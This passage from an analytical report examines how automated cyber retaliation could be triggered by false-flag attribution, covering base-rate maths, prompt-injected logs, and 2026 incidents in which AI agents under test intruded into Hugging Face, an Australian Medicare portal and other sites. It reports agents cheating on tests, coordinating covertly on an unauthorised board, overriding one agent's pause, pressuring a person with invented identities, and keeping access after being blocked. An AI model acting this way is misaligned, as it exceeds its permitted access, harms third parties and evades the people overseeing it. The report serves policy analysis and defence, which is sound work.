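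Software that acted on the perfect match could have attacked North Korean systems while Kim's sister was at the ceremony. Software that targeted the server controlling the malware would have hit a machine in Argentina. Its user had rented it through a Bulgarian reseller and managed it through a commercial privacy service's gateway in Norway that other customers presumably also used. Investigators got the purchase records by asking the reseller, and attacking the server would not have produced them.

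American intelligence sources were blaming Russia by 26 February, according to ITPro's *Kaspersky* (2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* announced charges in October 2020 against six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for this and other attacks. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) added that the GRU had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

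Turla, a hacking group widely linked to Russia, stole Iranian hackers' tools, searched for the Iranians' back doors on machines in at least 35 countries, and sometimes sent commands through their control servers, according to the NSA (2019), which issued its findings jointly with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The Iranians almost certainly didn't know. SC World's *Russian Turla group masqueraded as Iranian hackers* reported that the campaign lasted 18 months. RFE/RL noted that victims who investigated would have concluded that Iran had attacked them.

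The British centre published warnings in late 2017 and early 2018 describing how Turla used two of the tools, but did not announce until October 2019 that they were very likely Iranian. A program that attributed the tools to Turla would have blamed Russia for Iranian intrusions. If it had instead recognised the control servers as Iranian, it would have blamed Iran for Russian intrusions and struck machines that Iranian spies were also using.

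| Case | What people first believed | What investigators later found | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise | Possibly Iraq | Two Californian teenagers and an Israeli one | 24 days |
| TV5Monde | Islamic State | Russian military intelligence | Two months to suspect Russia, ten years for an official accusation |
| Olympic Destroyer | North Korea or China, among others | Russian military intelligence | Four weeks to expose the forgery, 32 months to charge anyone |
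| Turla | Turla was using its own tools | Turla was using Iranian ones | About two years |

### How often a match would be wrong

Even when a fingerprint is accurate, half of its matches can be false. Suppose a country suffers 1,000 serious intrusions, of which 20 come from state X. A fingerprint matches 95 per cent of X's intrusions and 2 per cent of everyone else's. It would produce 19 true matches and about 20 false ones (2 per cent of 980 is 19.6). If software retaliated against X at every match, slightly more than half its strikes would punish X for intrusions it hadn't carried out.

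The fingerprint is 47.5 times as likely to match an intrusion by X as an intrusion by someone else. But the other intrusions outnumber X's by 49 to one, so a match is about equally likely to come from X or from someone else.

A second check would greatly improve this. Suppose investigators spend a week on each match, using evidence unrelated to the fingerprint, such as a hosting company's payment records or an informant. They confirm 90 per cent of the true matches and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the false ones, which leaves about 17 true matches and one false one. The check lets two of X's intrusions go unpunished but prevents 19 wrongful strikes.

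Both calculations assume that nobody is trying to look like X. The lower rows of the table show the results if 30 of the 980 other intruders copy X well enough to match the fingerprint every time.

| Intruders copying X | Evidence | True matches | False matches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fingerprint only | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| None | Fingerprint and independent check | 17 | 1 | 95% |
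| 30 | Fingerprint only | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 30 | Fingerprint and independent check | 17 | 2 | 87% |
| 30 | Fingerprint and a check that the copies also pass | 17 | 31 | 36% |

The last row is the most worrying, because a second program that reads the same files may be fooled by the same forgery. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks, recommends checking whether different kinds of system data agree, but warns that related sensors can agree and still be wrong. The check that worked in the Olympic case compared the hidden record with the program's actual code. Software could easily do that today, but a careful forger would now make the two match.

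In a crisis, X would probably be behind more of the intrusions. If it were responsible for 100 of the 1,000, the fingerprint alone would be right 84 per cent of the time, and a government might reasonably trust the fingerprint more. But a provoker also has the most to gain from copying X during a crisis, so forgeries could increase too.

### Imitation by AI agents

Copying another hacking group's habits used to take skill and study. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do it from public descriptions. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the profiles of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, then set the agents against AI defenders on two test networks. On the office network, where the attackers broke in every time, between 55 and 80 per cent of the techniques they used appeared in the official profile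 of the group they were imitating.

The result is suggestive, but the agents probably wouldn't have fooled a careful investigator. They wrote no custom malware and didn't try to disguise their communications or destroy evidence, which are among the marks of a professional group. All five also opened with the same basic techniques, so part of each match may reflect what any competent intruder does. On the second network, a military one with better segmentation, the agents got almost nowhere and showed few traits of any group. The team's claim that attribution by technique is collapsing is too strong for 20 experiments, and several of its members work for Alias Robotics, which sells security AI.

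If many attackers use the same few models, their intrusions will start to look alike, and the 2 per cent in the example above could rise even if no one forges a signal.

Automated attribution doesn't seem ready to compensate for forged evidence. Balassone and colleagues cite work by Mezzi and colleagues, who found that language models were inconsistent and overconfident when attributing attacks, particularly when they had few labelled examples. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a test of language models on threat research, found that they still had trouble balancing missed threats against false alarms when sorting reports. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) includes a task in which a model must spot clues planted to imitate another group, a skill any system with authority to retaliate would need.

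Human experts do not set a very high standard. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Nick Carr of Microsoft said people are "regularly and willingly wrong on pretty important incidents" when he commented on the August memorandum about private companies. But an expert who is wrong usually has colleagues who disagree, and in 2018 the argument took place before anyone acted.

### Text written for the defender's AI

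An intruder writes part of the log that a defender reads, because the log records the web address he asked for and the username he tried, both of which can contain any text he chooses. This didn't matter much when a person or a fixed rule read the log, but a language model may treat the text as an instruction.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added misleading text to artificial log entries and asked a model to assess them. The model mislabelled attacks as harmless 68 per cent of the time when the text claimed to come from a security administrator, but never when the text told it to ignore its instructions. When the model summarised logs, text that mimicked their formatting misled it in 96 per cent of cases, usually by getting it to omit or play down the attack. The strongest defence cut the misleading text's average success rate across all tests from 26.6 to 11.8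 per cent.

The study tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may resist better. The model could give opinions but not act on them. The planted text was meant to hide attacks, whereas a provoker wants the defender to notice the attack and blame someone else. Provocation may be easier in one respect, because the attack can be real and the provoker has to fake only who carried it out.

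*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment closer to provocation, in which misleading status data led AI agents to compromise the computer clusters they managed. Filtering the data first stopped these attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work.

The sensible precaution is to separate what outsiders wrote from what the defender's own equipment recorded, and to act only on the equipment's records. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes this for cloud systems, though its prototype applies the separation in only one place. The precaution would stop a forged note from triggering a response, but it would not help when an attacker connects through a hijacked server in another country, because the defender's equipment would accurately record a genuine connection from that server.

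An attacker might also skip the deception and take over the defender's tools. In eight of Balassone and colleagues' ten runs on the office network, the attackers seized the program that the defenders used to monitor and command their computers, and controlled the computers through it. If a program like that could also act against foreign systems, an intruder could start an exchange by giving it an order. DefenseScoop reported that Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the US Army, raised a related worry about Project Griffin, telling companies that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". A defender should therefore keep the power to act against foreign systems out of the everyday tools that intruders try to capture.

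### Catalytic war

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn discussed how a third party might start a war between two others, under the name catalytic war. Lin's term catalytic escalation comes from this one. A smaller country might want the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy each other, or might want one of them to come to its rescue. The plan would be difficult and risky, because the country would need a nuclear weapon that seemed to come from one of the superpowers, and it would make enemies of both if they found out.

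A cyber provocation is far easier to stage than a nuclear explosion. The teenagers behind the Solar Sunrise intrusions alarmed the Pentagon on the eve of a possible war without trying to. But a cyberattack is also much less likely to start a war. States have usually let cyberattacks go unanswered, and a provoker would have to find two governments already close to fighting, at least one of which had authorized its software to act abroad.

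None of the four cases looks like an attempt to start a fight between two other countries. Turla seems to have wanted access and cover. American prosecutors treated the Olympic attack as retaliation for the ban on Russian athletes. According to ITPro, Kaspersky thought the attack was most likely meant to test whether the malware could fool researchers, in order to improve later forgeries. If Kaspersky was right, the restraint in 2018 is less reassuring than it looks, because attackers who test a method usually intend to use it.

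We know only about the forgeries that were exposed, which weakens the main objection to worrying about catalytic war. The objection is that investigators usually expose the forgers, as they did in each false-flag case here, and that exposure ought to discourage a state that would then have to face both of the countries it had tried to set against each other. If a forger had succeeded completely in 2016, the incident would now be in a database under the wrong country's name, and nobody can say how many such entries there are. Vitaly Kamluk, a researcher at the company that exposed the Olympic forgery, still told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible", according to Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*.

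Exposure doesn't seem to discourage the GRU much. French investigators were already looking at Russia two months after the TV5Monde attack, and less than three years later the GRU tried a more elaborate false flag. The six officers charged in 2020 live in Russia and are unlikely to stand trial.

Still, the objection is sound where people decide on the response. No victim in the four cases seems to have retaliated against the wrong party, and waiting four weeks would have been enough to recognise the Olympic forgery. But the objection is a poor defence of automatic retaliation, because the forgery would be exposed only after the strike. The state struck by mistake might accept an apology, but it might already have retaliated.

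Automation would also make a provoker's job easier by making the victim more predictable. If someone tries to trick a cabinet into attacking a neighbour, the ministers may refuse or wait for more evidence. A program with a fixed trigger is more likely to respond as the provoker wants, especially if the provoker can learn what the trigger is. This complicates the advice that states should make their thresholds clear to avoid inadvertent escalation. A government could publish how much damage it would tolerate but keep secret the evidence it uses to decide who caused it, which would inform a rival without giving a forger much to copy.

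Under the own-network rule, a forger could at most use the software to make two countries block some of each other's traffic. Officials could reverse the blocks once they had worked out who was responsible, even if that took a month.

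## Intrusions and damage that no leader ordered

No exchange of cyberattacks between states is publicly known to have involved automated systems acting on both sides. One could have happened in secret, and both governments might have mistaken a short one for an outage. The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 was mostly automated, but only on the attacking side, and the worms that attacked each other in 2004 were written by private individuals. The nearest evidence comes from cases in which software harmed people its owners had not meant to target, and other people then decided how to respond.

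### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet's makers wanted to damage centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, but the malware spread much further. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. The American oil company Chevron later said it had found Stuxnet in its network. Hardly anyone outside Iran suffered damage, because Stuxnet attacked only the plant's equipment.

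A Belarusian security firm found Stuxnet in June 2010, about a year after the worm's main versions began to spread. The New York Times attributed it to the United States and Israel in June 2012, but neither government has confirmed this. Iranian hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic later that year, possibly in reply. The countries that Stuxnet reached by accident do not seem to have retaliated.

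NotPetya's makers released it on 27 June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It wiped computers at companies whose networks included an office in Ukraine. The drug maker Merck put its losses at $870 million, FedEx at about $400 million and the shipping line Maersk at up to $300 million. Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers in ten days. NotPetya also reportedly hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, so its makers had either lost control of it or cared little where it spread.

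Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack within days. Britain and the United States waited until 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. The US Treasury imposed sanctions a month later, the European Union followed in 2020, and American prosecutors charged GRU officers that October. The attack cost about $10 billion, but no victim is publicly known to have responded with a comparable cyberattack.

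### Agents that broke into companies during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for its messaging system, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had chosen to run the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, but no one had picked Hugging Face as a target. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

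The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had noticed it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, staff linked it to the intrusion the next day, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked. For more than a week, OpenAI could not have stopped or explained the attack because it didn't know it was responsible.

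OpenAI had missed earlier chances to discover the problem. One of its teams saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages in late May, but the managers who handled a related failure on 5 July did not know how important those messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs.

Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices checking the company's account. Two hostile governments would hardly allow outsiders to check their accounts this closely. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorized.

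According to OpenAI, an agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline that no person knew about. The episode bears on whether an agent's own caution can act as a safeguard.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Boboila and colleagues place these incidents in the same class as the Hugging Face attack. In another case that summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malware during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the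 attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people.

### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had by then entered a foreign government's system, although nobody knew it yet. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent got into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. OpenAI later told the Australians that the agent had listed files, read some of the server's settings and written a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

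The dates below are Australian, and most come from emails released in parliament and set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
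| 11 September | The agency that runs Medicare finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises to a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review | 144 |

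OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said that staff had thought of the intrusion as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news report. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the intrusion at the time.

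The government took nine more days to tell its leader. Staff first had to check that the email was genuine and that the flaw existed, and they rated the incident "low" in impact. By 18 September a minister's office was worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first. The agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Officials were trying to contain the flaw and limit publicity about it, and the published emails up to that date contain no sign that anyone considered hitting back.

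Albanese called the intrusion "obviously unacceptable" and said that Australia had expressed "extreme concern" to Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia does not seem to have protested publicly to Washington. A taskforce started a review, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation. Marles told the public that the impact was "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

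According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and look at making it a crime to fail to prevent such incidents. The government accepted all the recommendations but did not release the review's findings. It also plans to set up a regulator that can impose penalties. OpenAI will probably face no penalty for this incident. HeadTopics reported that the agent had broken no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

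At the hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time while testing them. KBC reported that this monitoring had let the company alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

### Other government websites

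OpenAI's agents also misbehaved on American government sites that summer. One used credentials it had found online to collect public data from the Census Bureau, and others reposted public information from the SEC on an internet forum. Researchers at Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said an agent had also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights site. OpenAI said none of these incidents was a breach, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. The departments said they had found no access to private data and no damage.

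OpenAI disclosed the incidents on 25 September and paused training of its latest models a few hours later. President Trump responded that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites" (2026).

Transluce reported on 28 September that agents had made crude, apparently failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. The behaviour was consistent with that of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently link the attempts to the company. The Canadian government replied that it saw no sign of compromise. Attribution was still uncertain after four months, even though the target was in a friendly country and the researchers had studied OpenAI's agents elsewhere.

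An agent can also send a false alarm directly to a government. In July, an Anthropic model that was generating example tasks on randomly chosen webpages filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might know something about an unsolved murder. The form was marked as spam.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had hijacked, but that the Commission would not say when it received the report. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

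| Case | Who was harmed | Did anyone choose them? | Time until someone noticed | Time until the source was named publicly | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | An Iranian plant, and owners of about 100,000 computers | Only the plant | About a year | Three years, in the press | Iran possibly retaliated against banks |
| NotPetya | Ukraine, and companies worldwide | Ukraine, yes; the rest is disputed | Hours | Days by Ukraine, eight months by Britain and the US | Sanctions and criminal charges |
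| Hugging Face | One American company, and some of its users | No | Five days or less by the victim, eight by OpenAI | Ten days | Pressure from US lawmakers |
| Anthropic's tests | Three organisations | No | Unclear | Three months or more for the earliest | No specific response known |
| Medicare portal | An Australian agency | No | 54 days or less by OpenAI, 84 by the agency | 97 days | Inquiries, then plans for new laws |
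| US government sites | Little or no harm reported | No | Unclear | Up to a few months | System checks |
| Canadian archive | No harm found | Probably not | Up to four months | Still uncertain | A review |

### Why nobody struck back

When OpenAI's email arrived, the agent had finished its work 83 days earlier, so Australia had nothing left to stop. Its restraint therefore shouldn't be credited to the slow pace of the people involved. The slowness also did some harm, since the flaw stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it, and anyone else could have found it. Software that blocked the agent on 19 June would have been an improvement and would have needed no authority outside the agency's own network.

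Friendly relations probably helped. Australia is an American ally, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that its government wants American AI companies to invest there. Still, the two countries were already arguing about Australia's rules for technology firms, and a more hostile government could have reacted much more strongly to the incident. All three national governments publicly identified in these cases are American or allied, so their reactions cannot be compared with a rival's. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents, and some of them may be in less friendly countries.

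The company's admission settled who was responsible. Australian investigators already had a description of what the agent had done and only had to check it. Canada received no admission and reacted just as mildly, but the attempts there had failed.

NotPetya is the best test of these explanations, because Russia was a rival, denied responsibility and caused enormous damage. Governments still responded with sanctions and charges, so restraint doesn't seem to depend on friendship or a confession. In both cases, though, officials had plenty of time and no deaths to respond to. The simplest explanation for Australia's restraint is probably the one Marles gave, that not much had happened. The Medicare case is therefore reassuring about minor accidents but is weak evidence of how a government would react if an agent shut down a hospital.

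### The same accident between rivals

Suppose the same agent had been looking for Chinese health statistics and had entered a ministry's server during a confrontation over Taiwan. Suppose too that the ministry's security staff, unlike the Australians, had noticed within an hour. They would have seen an intruder on a rented American server reading settings, listing files and writing a test file. They could have taken the test file, which OpenAI considered a harmless detail, for a saboteur's check on whether he could alter the system.

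Beijing asks Washington about it. American officials check with Cyber Command and the NSA and truthfully deny any involvement. Nobody thinks to ask OpenAI, which in the real case took up to 54 days to find the intrusion. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September would not help much, because the American official answering it would not know about the intrusion either.

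The denial would also be hard to believe. Chinese officials can read Help Net Security's report that the US Army wants its ECHOTRIBBLE agents to copy themselves onto nearby devices and then erase themselves. If OpenAI confessed two months later, those officials might reasonably suspect a cover story.

Some real incidents would look even worse to a nervous government. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes one in which an agent that was asked to find public information changed an organisation's internal system, kept its access after the changes were reversed, and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. On a power company's network, this would be hard to distinguish from the planted access that states fear finding in a crisis.

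Automatic blocking might add to the suspicion. Albanese said that the Medicare agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". An agent that looks for another way in after every block leaves the same log as a determined attacker, so officials could easily mistake its persistence for hostility. Neither program would be retaliating, since the agent would be trying to finish a research task and the other program would be protecting a server. Blocking would still be the right response.

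If the ministry's software could also disable foreign machines, it would probably hit a server belonging to an American cloud company. The company's engineers might treat the loss as an outage and restart the server, ending the exchange. The exchange would continue without people only if the United States had software that identified the loss as a Chinese attack and was allowed to respond.

Chinese officials would more likely respond themselves, after spending a few hours on an alarming log and hearing an American denial they didn't believe. They might order a limited strike on an American network, thinking it a fair reply to a military intrusion, and Washington would see the strike as unprovoked. This would be inadvertent escalation that began with an accident, and only the agent looking up statistics would be automated.

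OpenAI notified New South Wales within 48 hours, which suggests that companies can close much of the gap that makes this possible. In a crisis, a government would need to know within hours, and the company would have to tell its own government as well as the victim, so that officials in Washington knew what had happened when the other government called.

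## Hotlines and confidence-building measures between states

An official who takes such a call needs a working line and a caller who believes him. Governments have built lines for this purpose since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The Moscow–Washington hotline opened the next year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship off the Sinai coast, President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were heading to the area, and Premier Kosygin replied in about an hour. That would still be a fast reply between rivals, since most of the hour is spent deciding what to say.

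### American and Russian links

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three links for cyber incidents. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange data on malware. The White House's cybersecurity coordinator would have a direct telephone line to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. Formal questions about a serious incident would go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices that have exchanged notices of missile launches since 1988. Duty officers staff the centres day and night, so a message should reach a person within minutes, but there is no deadline for the government to reply.

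The White House used the centres on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, to warn Russia about interfering in it. Moscow's reply was reportedly noncommittal, and WikiLeaks kept publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. American officials found no sign that Russia had altered votes, but it is unclear whether this message, a warning Obama had given Putin in person in September, or neither was responsible. The link carried the message without trouble, but the message was delayed because officials had argued for months about what to say after the theft of Democratic Party files became public in June.

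The war in Ukraine put more strain on these links. In April 2022 a Russian Security Council official said Washington had closed the cyber channel between the White House and the Kremlin. The centres stayed open, and on 21 November 2024 Russia used them to notify the United States about half an hour before it fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman said the notice was sent automatically. Both governments strongly want to avoid misreading a missile launch, and the notice follows a standard form and discloses only what radar would soon detect, whereas a government usually has to admit to a cyber operation before it can explain it.

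### Calls that Beijing did not take

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2015 to set up a hotline for cybercrime cases that had stalled between their investigators. Law-enforcement and security officials would answer it, and the two governments promised "timely" replies without setting a deadline. They tested the line in 2016. The ministerial talks that included the hotline lapsed after 2017, and there is no public record of its use in a crisis.

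China's armed forces provide the best evidence of how the country treats such lines when relations are strained. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talking. The two countries' top diplomats met in Munich two weeks later, but Austin had no substantive conversation with a Chinese defence minister until April 2024. In May 2023 the Pentagon said that China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for senior military contact since 2021.

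These failures were political rather than technical. Chinese officials treat military contact partly as a favour they can withdraw in protest, and Chinese analysts often argue that safety arrangements encourage American ships and aircraft to come closer. A government that reasons this way is least likely to answer a hotline in a crisis, when contact is most needed.

### Lists of contacts at the OSCE and the UN

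Most states have no hotline to each other, so international bodies have tried to ensure that they at least know whom to contact. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, adopted eleven voluntary cyber confidence-building measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. Members name contact points for cyber incidents, and one measure encourages them to consult each other when they fear a misunderstanding. OSCE staff test the contact points by sending them messages.

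An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers wiped modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The damage spread across Europe and cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 German wind turbines. The OSCE's contact list is meant to help states explain this sort of spillover, but nothing public suggests that its contacts produced an explanation. Western governments did not blame Russia until May. The measures depend on the state behind an incident wanting to clear it up.

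The United Nations opened a similar directory in May 2024, and more than a hundred states had joined within about a year. Each can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, though they may not be available when a message arrives. In July 2025 the UN's members agreed on a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to succeed the temporary working group that had set up the directory. The forum is designed for negotiating rules, not for handling emergencies. The directory would probably help most between countries that have little contact, for example when a hospital in a small state is under attack from a server on another continent.

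### The AI incident channel of 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the newest hotline to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi accepted the idea five days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which nearly match. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence", and said the next exchange of views would occur "by November". China's State Council wrote "AI incidents" and "in November".

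Neither text gives much detail on how the channel will work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the channel had no start date and no list of incidents that would justify using it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that by mid-November an investor who spoke to AFP was still asking what counts as an incident and "who sits at each end".

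Economic officials are part of the answer to the second question. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Bessent leads for the United States and He Lifeng, a vice premier, for China. Both have influence with their presidents, which matters a great deal, but neither runs an army or a spy agency, and a duty officer at the Treasury would have to ask Cyber Command whether an intrusion was American. The arrangement might also suffer if the trade talks went badly. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

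Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what should trigger a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would exclude an agent like the one that entered the Australian Medicare portal, although an intrusion that does no damage can still alarm officials during a confrontation. Triolo's lower threshold would cover it but would produce more notices, and officials who received several a week might stop reading them carefully.

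Triolo said each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wanted anything that touched nuclear command systems to reach the two leaders quickly.

It is unclear whether the US-China talks on AI planned for November took place. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed formal talks for the 27th. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming, and no report that they happened seems to have appeared by the end of the month. The agenda at least covered the right subjects. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share, and what should follow if a side fails to report.

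### How much damage an hour allows

If arranging a call took an hour, two automated systems exchanging a round every thirty seconds would complete 120 rounds in that time. A call can end such an exchange, but it can't prevent those rounds. The table shows the damage the side hit first would suffer before a call took effect, counting the first disruption as 1 and using the loop gains from the earlier examples.

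| Exchange | Call takes 10 minutes (20 rounds) | Call takes an hour (120 rounds) | Call takes a day (2,880 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop gain 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Loop gain 1 | 20 | 120 | 2,880 |
| Loop gain 1.44, both sides capped at severity 3 | 56 | 356 | About 8,600 |
| Loop gain 1.44, the side hit first stops after two replies | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In the first and last rows, the exchange ends before anyone answers the phone, but a call could still stop frightened officials from restarting it by hand. In the middle rows, a faster line helps a lot, though a limit on replies helps more and doesn't depend on Beijing answering.

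Whether a call after an hour is soon enough depends on what each round does. If each round suspends a server for ten minutes, 120 rounds add up to 20 hours of server downtime, and no government would go to war over that. If each round wipes a different organisation's records, 120 organisations have lost theirs before the two officials speak. A government that could tolerate $12 million of damage before a call would have to limit each round to $100,000 of damage, which rules out wiping almost anything important.

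An hour is an optimistic estimate of how long it takes to reach the other side. In the 2023 balloon case, it took more than a year to reach the other side's defence minister. The fastest notice that OpenAI is known to have given a government about a hack by its agents took up to 48 hours, or 5,760 rounds of 30 seconds each. Agreements suited to automated systems would have to work before officials can speak, and ideally would not require a call at all.

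### Stand-down messages and agreed pauses

The software itself could send the message. Suppose Blue's system has disabled a Red server and then reached its limit of two replies. It could send Red's system a short text in an agreed format, listing the addresses it had acted against, when it stopped and how long it would stay stopped. Blue would attach a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The two governments would have exchanged public keys months earlier, perhaps through their embassies. Red's system would check the signature in a fraction of a second and take no action against Blue for the same period.

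The signature on a stand-down message proves who sent it but not that the sender has stopped. Red can see whether attacks on its own servers have ceased, but it can't see code that Blue has left dormant elsewhere. Blue might also send a stand-down to gain time to prepare a worse attack. Red can reduce that danger by having its system suspend only its action abroad and keep blocking attacks, so that a false stand-down gains Blue very little. A thief who stole the signing key could do more harm, especially by stopping one side while attacking under the other's name.

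Deniability is a bigger obstacle. By signing, a government confirms that its software affected those servers, which most governments prefer not to do. The wording could help if Blue promised that any software under its control would leave the listed addresses alone until a set time, without saying that any had ever affected them.

States could instead agree on the pause itself, for example that any exchange reaching two replies stops for four hours while officials talk. They would disagree about the count, because each would count only the attacks it noticed and might include some by criminals. An adversary could also provoke a pause just before a real attack, but as with the stand-down, this would gain it little if blocking continued during the pause. Either government can halt its own software without an agreement, but with one, the other side knows why the replies have stopped and is less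 likely to take the silence for weakness or preparation for an attack.

No government seems to have publicly proposed either measure for cyber operations. However, Russia's automatic missile notice suggests that rivals can tolerate machine-sent messages when the contents are routine enough.

### Targets that both sides leave alone

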